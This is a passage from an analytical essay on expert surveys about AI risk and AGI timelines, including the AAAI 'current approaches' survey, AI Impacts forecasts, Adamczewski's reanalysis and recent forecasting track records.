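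The airplane example is a sound answer to people who say that nothing need be done about AI until most experts expect a disaster. But much of its force comes from facts about aviation. Engineers have seen thousands of planes fly safely and a few fail, and they almost never warn that one will explode, so a warning from 30% of them would be extraordinary. Nobody knows how often AI researchers would give a 10% chance of extinction for a technology that was safe, so their warning could be much weaker evidence than the engineers'.

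AI also gives people no simple way of refusing to board. A precaution is worth taking, on an ordinary cost-benefit view, if:

reduction in the probability of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the precaution

A passenger who stays in the terminal avoids the entire risk of dying in the explosion. Suppose instead that two rival countries are each building AGI, and that each project has an independent 5% chance of destroying humanity. If both go ahead, the total risk is about 9.8%. If one stops, its citizens still face the 5% risk from the other, and they may also lose a war or a market. The Trump administration reasons partly along these lines. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reply that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Conitzer also treats the choice as a game between two parties who are both deciding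 whether to start.

If a survey covers only the probability of extinction, its results can at best estimate the total risk. They do not show how much a given law or treaty would reduce that risk. If the risk is 5%, the right policy depends on whether a pause would lower it to 4.9% or eliminate it.

The airplane comparison, however, makes the risk from AI seem more acceptable than it is, in two respects. Passengers accept a risk for themselves in exchange for a trip they want, while AI developers would be accepting one for everybody, including people who never agreed to it and people not yet born. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also leave no survivors to improve the next design. It is therefore reasonable to tolerate only a smaller probability of such a catastrophe than of a plane crash.

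### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the numbers themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count past cases, but AI has never caused extinction, and nothing similar enough has happened to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth because they have a theory of how it moves, and AI researchers have no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that relies on it is treating guesses as measurements.

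They also doubt that a good forecasting record would help, since such records mostly concern events that are not rare. A simple calculation supports this doubt. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true probability is 1 in 10,000, the forecasts are a hundred times too high, but most likely none of the disasters will happen. Even if 1% were correct, there would be a 37% chance that none happened. A hundred uneventful outcomes therefore favor the lower figure by only about 2.7 to 1, and an observer would need many more to detect the error.

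Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as strengthening society's defenses against the harms AI might cause.

A defender of the airplane argument can answer that doing nothing is also a policy. A government that lets companies build whatever they like is acting as though the risk were small enough to ignore, and it has no reliable probability to support that either. Governments have to make decisions about many dangers whose probability no one can calculate, such as nuclear war. If a 5% estimate is unreliable, the true figure could be higher as well as lower.

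This reply works against anyone who treats the lack of a good estimate as grounds for complacency, but it doesn't justify using the 5% in the inequality above. If plausible values run from one in a million to one in five, the case for a drastic precaution such as an international ban depends almost entirely on which value one picks, and the surveys can't settle that. The case for more modest precautions depends on it much less. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, would be worthwhile at nearly any probability in that range, because the reports would also help with ordinary accidents.

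### Whether experts know what ought to be done

Polls of experts increasingly ask about policy as well as risk. In the newest example, a survey that Sandle reported on November 7, 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Sandle presents it as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. How well the survey supports that interpretation depends on whom the pollsters invited, how many replied and what options they were given.

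Small differences in wording matter when survey results are used in public argument. About four in ten of UCL's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, but this doesn't mean they support a slowdown, since a researcher content with the existing pace would also have disagreed. The category "slowing or stopping" combines people who want an extra year of testing with people who want a permanent ban. The 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for neither, only for the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. Polls of the public have the same problem. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

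Better wording would not explain why anyone should defer to the answer. "AI development should slow down" combines several judgments, including how dangerous the next systems will be and whether extra time would make them safer. AI researchers know more than most people about both, but far less than they know about training a model. Whether China would comply with an agreement is a question for diplomats and intelligence analysts. How much risk is worth accepting in return for new medicines or a military advantage is a question of values, and a machine-learning researcher's opinion on it should count no more than anyone else's.

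A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, separated some of these judgments. It asked national security experts for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe and for the highest probability they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the report on the survey, says that for 61% of them, the probability they expected was at or above their own limit. Asking for both numbers is an improvement, because two people who agree on a 5% risk may have limits of 1% and 20%, and would then disagree about policy despite agreeing about the risk. The answers may have soon become outdated. According to the lead author, many respondents had revised their predictions in the months before the survey, and several incidents involving loss of control of advanced models took place after it closed.

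Individual experts often combine an estimate of the risk with a judgment about whether that risk is acceptable. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high". His knowledge of how AI models work lends some support to the estimate. Most people would probably agree that 10% is too high, but that judgment doesn't require his training.

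Other policy questions fall closer to what researchers know. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% said that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. People who work in a field can see which of its problems are neglected, so their answer deserves some weight, even though researchers rarely call for less research. By contrast, UCL asked researchers about training data, and 47% of those in universities and 43% of those in industry said that companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work. In a separate poll, 37% of the British public agreed, and a quarter didn't know. The researchers may have known more about how companies use the data, but what creators are owed isn't a technical question.

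A majority of AI researchers in favor of slowing down would still be worth knowing about, partly because that position would go against their apparent interests. Their jobs and grants depend on the growth of AI, so self-interest explains their opinion less well than it would explain a call for more spending. It could still play a part, since a slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead, and might appeal to university researchers if it let them catch up with industry. A pollster could check by reporting the answers separately for leading companies, their smaller rivals and universities. If all three groups wanted to slow down, the result would be hard to attribute to any one group's interests.

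## The AAAI survey on whether current methods can reach AGI

AI researchers know more about whether a training method can lead to AGI than about whether society should slow AGI development. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community about methods and published the result in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Journalists soon presented the figure as a verdict on the whole AI industry.

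### Who answered

The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers selected by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi. It was meant to gather the opinion of the entire AAAI community, and 475 people responded, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. The report's introduction gives no response rate, so outsiders can't work out how far non-response bias could change the result, though they can for the AI Impacts survey.

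Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). The percentages in the ethics chapter fit a group of 160 people, or about a third of all respondents. At most 475 people answered the AGI question that produced the 76% figure, though news reports gave 475 as the actual number. If a third of the respondents answered it, the 76% would represent about 120 people.

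A mostly academic sample may lean toward skepticism. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who suggests that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. A survey inside one of those companies would lean toward optimism for the same reason. Companies also have huge investments to justify, and academics who study alternatives to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, benefit if people think an alternative is necessary.

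Not all of the report's contributors were skeptics. Peter Norvig of Google contributed to its chapter on AGI. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents, he co-wrote a 2023 piece arguing that existing language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

### What counts as a current approach

"Scaling up" usually means training a larger model on more data with more computing power. "Current AI approaches" is vaguer, since it could mean LLMs, neural networks in general, or all AI research at the time. A respondent might doubt LLMs but have high hopes for AI research as a whole.

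Journalists mostly chose the narrowest reading. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced the phrase with "large language models". TechSpot wrote about adding computing power and data to current models. Barfield reported that most academics seemed to agree with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. That inference is fair only if the respondents were thinking of LLMs.

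The headlines also overstated the conclusion. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* called the industry's strategy a dead end, but a technology can fall short of AGI and still earn back its cost. Thomas Dietterich, an AAAI panelist, told Live Science that some of the new companies would probably be "wildly successful". Gizmodo attributed the doubts to "a panel of hundreds", conflating the 24 panelists with the survey respondents.

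The meaning of "current approaches" has changed since AAAI's panel did its work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. These models use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers have since built agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, often in teams. *Position* argues that such systems, rather than one ever-larger model, are the likely path to AGI.

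If a team of agents running on large language models reached AGI in 2028, a skeptic from 2025 could say that scaling alone had failed, because agents were needed. An AI company could reply that the agents were scaled-up language models with some extra software. Nobody could settle the dispute from AAAI's wording. A better question would specify a component and a test, such as whether a system built around a neural network trained to predict text will be able to do a particular list of jobs.

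### Possible in principle, by this method, or by 2040

Doubts about one method are weak evidence about whether people can build AGI. A researcher might give scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI and some other method a further 75%. AAAI would count this researcher among the 76% who doubt scaling, even though the researcher thinks AGI is 95% likely.

The University College London survey asked a broader question and got a different pattern of answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is "inevitable", 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* paraphrased this as a belief that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and noted that the question had no timeline. The result is compatible with AAAI's, because a person can think both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling is unlikely to produce it. If the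 same people had given both sets of answers, at least 27% of them would have had to hold both views, since AAAI's 76% and this survey's 51% add up to 127%.

"Inevitable" is also a much stronger word than "possible". Someone who thinks a war or a worldwide ban could prevent AGI should disagree that it is inevitable, even if they are sure engineers could build it. Others may have been objecting to hype. Among researchers who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who did. So the share who think AGI is impossible is probably well below 24%.

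A layperson can judge whether AGI is possible in principle without a poll, because the main argument is easy to follow. The human brain is a physical system with general intelligence, so a machine could have it too unless some necessary feature of brains is impossible to reproduce. Researchers' opinions still help, because researchers would probably know of a technical obstacle. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI defends the view that intelligence needs a body, which chatbots lack, yet it sees "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents with human-level performance or beyond. When critics of the leading method agree with its supporters that the goal is achievable, a reasonable observer should give that considerable weight. But Kristian Kersting, a prominent German AI researcher, told Barfield that matching human intelligence would take "a long time, if ever".

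Researchers' agreement is better evidence about whether a particular method will work than about extinction risk, because testing methods is their job. But AAAI notes that the leading models cost too much for universities to develop, so most of its respondents had little direct experience of scaling one up. Company researchers have that experience, but they also have a financial interest in the answer. An observer should therefore treat the 76% as moderate evidence about the methods of early 2025.

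Experts did not agree on a deadline for AGI. In fall 2023, the research center Imagining the Digital Future asked 231 experts and analysts whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of them, 45% thought it likely and 49% thought it unlikely. The question was about scientific consensus, and AGI could exist for years before scientists agree that it does.

### Why researchers thought current methods would fall short

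One argument is that scaling brings diminishing returns. In a typical scaling law, a model's error at predicting text falls as a power of the computing power C used to train it:

error = constant × C^(−a)

If a is 0.05, halving the error takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much computing power. *Position* accepts that scaling works but argues that these shrinking gains make it a bottleneck. The argument's weakness is that nobody knows how low the error must go. A small improvement in predicting text might bring a large improvement in ability, and a better training method can lower the whole curve.

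Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organize AAAI's report, has a more fundamental objection. He told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a fixed series of steps without looping back. He argues that such a circuit has to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so it needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. He cites Go programs that play at a superhuman level, yet ordinary players can easily beat them.

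This objection applies less to reasoning models, which can write down an intermediate result and read it back, and so take more steps on a harder problem. But the circuit producing each step may still have gaps. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which leading reasoning models faltered as problems became more complex. Arvind Narayanan told New Scientist that giving models more time to think was "unlikely to be a silver bullet".

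Other researchers point to missing abilities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarizes the list from AAAI's report: current systems struggle with long-term planning and causal reasoning, can't learn continuously, and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. The lack of continual learning may be the strongest objection on the list. A standard language model stops learning when its training ends, so it can't get better at a job over months the way a new employee does. It isn't obvious that more training of the same kind would fix this.

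Many of AAAI's respondents thought that reaching AGI would also require symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives a good example in support of the idea. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, says a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about how objects in a scene relate. Her system, which combines a neural network with symbolic AI, needs a tenth as many examples to do the same, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

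Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks adding hand-built symbols is probably a mistake. He argues that since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly built human insights into their programs and been beaten by simpler methods that search and learn with more computing power. Mao's result is consistent with this, because it shows that neural networks are wasteful, not that they can't learn the task. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, that waste may not matter much.

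### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Some of the skeptics' supporting claims soon looked wrong. According to Live Science, some respondents said that benchmark scores had plateaued and that OpenAI's rumored GPT-5 had never appeared. By the fall of 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

Mathematics was one of the skeptics' examples. In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky quotes Rossi's 2025 complaint that models that solved Olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has since set a record of 170 on a mathematics index from the research group Epoch AI. It scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

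Progress was especially fast on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instruction. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that leading models scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. MindStudio, a software company, explains that the adapter used for the earlier GPT-6 Astra preserves the model's reasoning between steps. So part of the gain came from software around the model, and AAAI's wording leaves unclear whether such software counts as a current method. MindStudio adds that ARC Prize cautions against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

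Progress on long software tasks is large but incomplete. Terminal Bench 4.0 tests long, messy jobs that a programmer would do by typing commands. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on it, up from 37% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

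Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are a useful check on such scores, since benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% in October on Epoch's own grading scheme. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

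These are failures of judgment, and they fit the skeptics' view that something is missing. But the best score rose 17 points within a month, which doesn't look much like a dead end. Epoch's tasks also come from a single small employer, and an all-or-nothing standard can hide steady improvement until a model has nearly met it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI narrowly, as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. That definition excludes physical work and most dealings with other people, so even a model that fully met it would not satisfy AAAI's embodied-AI researchers.

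AI's record in 2026 should still change an observer's mind somewhat. Someone who trusted the survey might have given current methods, broadly defined to include reasoning models and agents, a 20% chance of reaching AGI. If progress this fast is three times as likely when those methods can reach AGI as when they can't, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, and the probability rises to 43%. The factor of three is only a guess. It would be higher for someone who had predicted a plateau, and lower for someone who had expected AI to master proofs and programs, where a computer can check the answer, but to fail at judgment and learning on the job.

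Nothing so far refutes the 76% outright. No system has clearly reached AGI, something judged "unlikely" can still happen, and the systems of 2026 are more than scaled-up versions of those the respondents knew. But many respondents have probably changed their minds since, in either direction. Anyone who quotes the figure as what AI researchers think now is relying on answers at least 20 months old.

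## Survey forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and their record

The AAAI survey asked whether current methods would reach AGI, but not when. Other teams have asked AI researchers for dates since at least 1972. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but people can check whether the forecast dates are stable and whether forecasters predicted nearer events correctly.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

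Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked survey respondents in 2012 and 2013 by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts later used the same term but required the machine to do every task, not just most professions.

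| Group | Invited | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four | 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's and eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. The plain average of the four groups' medians is 2047. Müller and Bostrom had hosted the AGI conferences, so those attendees knew who was asking and replied most often, supplying 72 of the 170 responses. The attendees had also chosen to go to a conference for people who want to build general intelligence, which is a clear selection effect.

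The 90% date, 2075, is too early for a different reason. Müller and Bostrom calculated it without the 28 people (16.5%) who ticked "never" when asked for a 90% date.

People who think the idea is confused may not bother to answer such a survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who gave a keynote speech at the first of these conferences, refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom tried to find out how common this was. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Only two of the highly cited authors and one philosophy attendee did. Compared with their own group's median, the two authors expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, and the philosophy attendee expected it 55 years later.

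Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but they warned that the sample was very small, and it was too small to give much reassurance. Even if 70% of the non-respondents expected later dates than the median respondent, there would be a 22% chance that at least two out of three would give earlier ones. The other 25 didn't answer personal emails either, and people with Dreyfus's opinion seem more likely than most not to answer. Following up with non-respondents was still a good idea, and a team with money to pay them for answers could learn a lot from it.

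### Always about 25 years away

Müller and Bostrom did not expect the dates to be accurate. They cite Armstrong, Sotala and O hEigeartaigh's 2014 study of famous AI predictions as evidence that such predictions often fail, and add that forecasts tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when anyone asks. If experts would have said "25 years" in 1975, 2000 and 2025, the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an observer learns almost nothing from it about how near AGI is.

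The older polls that Müller and Bostrom collected fit this pattern only loosely. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and their most common answer for when machines would have adult human intelligence was more than 50 years, which turned out to be right. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Six years later, 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said there would never be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The Dartmouth question set a much higher bar and was put to different people, so the gap does not show that opinion in the field changed that fast.

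More recent surveys put the median date for AGI 24 to 39 years ahead. A small 2011 survey of conference attendees gave 2050, Müller and Bostrom's gave 2040, and the AI Impacts surveys gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The definitions vary, so these dates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the median date was about the same in 2023 as in 2011, after 12 years of work on AI that included the arrival of chatbots that could write essays and code.

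### The AI Impacts dates

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that this was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. AI Impacts says that expected times to human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the two surveys, which were 14 months apart and had mostly identical questions. ChatGPT came out in between and may well have changed many researchers' minds.

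The five-decade drop was in the forecast for a second milestone, full automation of labor. The survey defines this as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is defined the same way, but for tasks. In 2023 the researchers surveyed put full automation at 2116, 69 years after HLMI. The two dates should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

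The two sets of questions differed in other ways. People asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while those asked about full automation first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded them how varied jobs are. Neither difference could justify a gap of 69 years. Slow adoption should not explain it either, because both definitions told respondents to consider only what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

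Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format), and their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format), and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. The chance of HLMI therefore reaches 50% in 2043 in the first format and in 2063 in the second. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

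A person with a settled opinion about HLMI would give matching answers in both formats. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% may suggest that it will do so fairly soon, while a respondent asked for the chance "within 10 years" can type a low number. Whatever the cause, changing the format moves the forecast date by more than the 13-year shift that made news in 2023.

The change in forecasts between surveys is better evidence than the forecast dates themselves. A questionnaire that biases answers in one direction will probably bias them by about the same amount the next year, so comparing the two surveys should remove most of the bias. Someone who distrusts both the 2060 and 2047 forecasts can still believe that AI researchers came to expect human-level machines sooner.

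### How Adamczewski gets 2073

To turn thousands of answers into one date, an analyst first estimates each respondent's probability for every year. Each respondent gives only three points, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50, so the analyst draws a smooth curve through or near them. The analyst then combines the curves. AI Impacts took the mean of the probabilities for each year, and its median date is the year when that mean reaches 50%.

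Adamczewski reworked both steps. He found that the type of curve AI Impacts used often can't pass through all three points, and in the worst cases ignores one entirely. Replacing it made very little difference to the combined result. He changed that result substantially by taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and by pooling the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, giving each equal weight.

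| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The mean and the median differ because researchers disagree so much. If three in five researchers give full automation by some year a 2% chance and the other two give it 98%, the mean is about 40% and the median is 2%. Adamczewski found something like this in the real answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100, with one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. A mean of 50% would then come from two groups who are fairly sure of opposite answers, with hardly anyone thinking the chances are even.

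Averaging the years directly doesn't solve the problem. A few people gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean, and pooling two inconsistent answers with equal weight is a convention, so his 2073 isn't the true consensus date either. He recommends more strongly that people stop quoting a single year. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, and showing how far they disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

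Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the later date for full automation. A reader of the six would think that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people by about 2047, and would not learn that researchers gave a date many decades later when asked a slightly different question.

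### The forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for the next year can be checked. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the scores in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

The respondents were far from a random sample of AI researchers, since AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

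| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
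| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, with some forecasts too high and others too low. Many gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On four of the five benchmarks, between 77% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, which is good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, even though they were predicting the score a year later. People who answered afterward forecast too high a score, and the two errors largely canceled out in the combined median.

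The revenue miss is more interesting because these forecasters were among the most bullish people anyone could have asked. The survey gave them a starting figure that was already out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the miss. Actual combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

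People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was well within chance. So a good forecast of next year's test scores is little or no evidence that the forecaster is right about AGI. Epoch AI suggests this is because some people with later dates expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as everyone else does, but think the scores are weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing real work.

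### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks at a longer period and more kinds of forecaster. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they said would happen within six months took between six and 18 months.

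Some of the misses are large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters thought AI would take until the end of 2026 to reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take a person three hours, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

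Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, 28 years before the median date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports a forecast that held up better. Its panel of 339 experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is consistent with an early success. Todd had given an AI solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

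Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and the conclusion favors the view he had already argued for in 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he lists his own failures, and the numbers are easy to check. He also reports that caution was right about the economy, where most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now and there has been none.

The good record of company leaders deserves less credit than it seems to, because someone who always says a breakthrough is six months away will look right whenever progress is fast. To judge whether the leaders can tell fast periods from slow ones, an observer would also need their forecasts from a period when progress was slow.

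### Correcting for a shared mistake

If everyone's forecasts have been too slow, an observer might simply move the experts' dates forward. To see how far, it helps to split a forecast into two parts:

years until AGI = distance still to cover ÷ speed of progress

Suppose a researcher in 2023 expected HLMI in 24 years, but AI turned out to be progressing twice as fast as the researcher had assumed. If the researcher was right about how much progress HLMI requires, it will take 12 years and arrive in 2035 instead of 2047.

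That is too large a correction for most observers to make, because the misses are not independent. Todd attributes many of his to uncertainty about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Nobody knew in early 2025, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on every benchmark, so a dozen such misses are closer to one observation than to twelve. An observer might reasonably guess that half of the error, measured in doublings, was a lasting bias and half was a one-time surprise. They would then correct the speed by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2, which shortens 24 years to 17 and gives 2040.

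The correction also goes out of date. Todd says he had fixed his mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate from then on. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts respondents moved their date 13 years earlier. Anyone who moves a late-2026 forecast earlier because forecasters were too slow in 2024 may be correcting an error that the forecasters have already fixed.

A bigger difficulty is that nothing so far tests forecasters' view of how much is left to do. Benchmarks and revenue test only whether they got the speed right. If they have underestimated both by the same factor, their original date is correct. AI researchers have underestimated the remaining work before. Müller and Bostrom recall that the field's founders promised human-level AI within a few decades of 1956, and those promises failed because the problem was much harder than it looked. The direction of a shared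 error can also change. An observer in 1975 who had noticed this optimism and pushed every later forecast further into the future to correct for it would have done badly in the 2020s.

The record supports moving an old consensus date somewhat earlier, by years rather than decades. It gives stronger support for widening the range around that date, because people who were 80% sure of their forecasts of revenue a year ahead were right 58% of the time, and we shouldn't expect them to be better calibrated about 2050.

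The correction doesn't carry over to the risk of catastrophe, because faster progress makes AGI this century more likely but isn't direct evidence of how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AGI catastrophe at 8%. Complete certainty that AGI is coming would raise that estimate only to 10% if the expert had thought AGI 80% likely, but to 80% if the expert had thought it 10% likely. How much faster progress should change a risk estimate therefore depends on how likely the expert had thought AGI was, which a survey's median risk estimate doesn't show. Faster progress could also leave less time for safety research, but that argument needs separate support, which the forecasting record doesn't provide.

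Opinions about risk don't follow opinions about timing very closely. The four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave median dates for high-level machine intelligence within ten years of each other, but their average probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe ranged from 6% in the Greek association to 24% at the AGI conferences.

### The November 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project revised its dates several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of the evaluation organization METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and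 the dates hardly changed.

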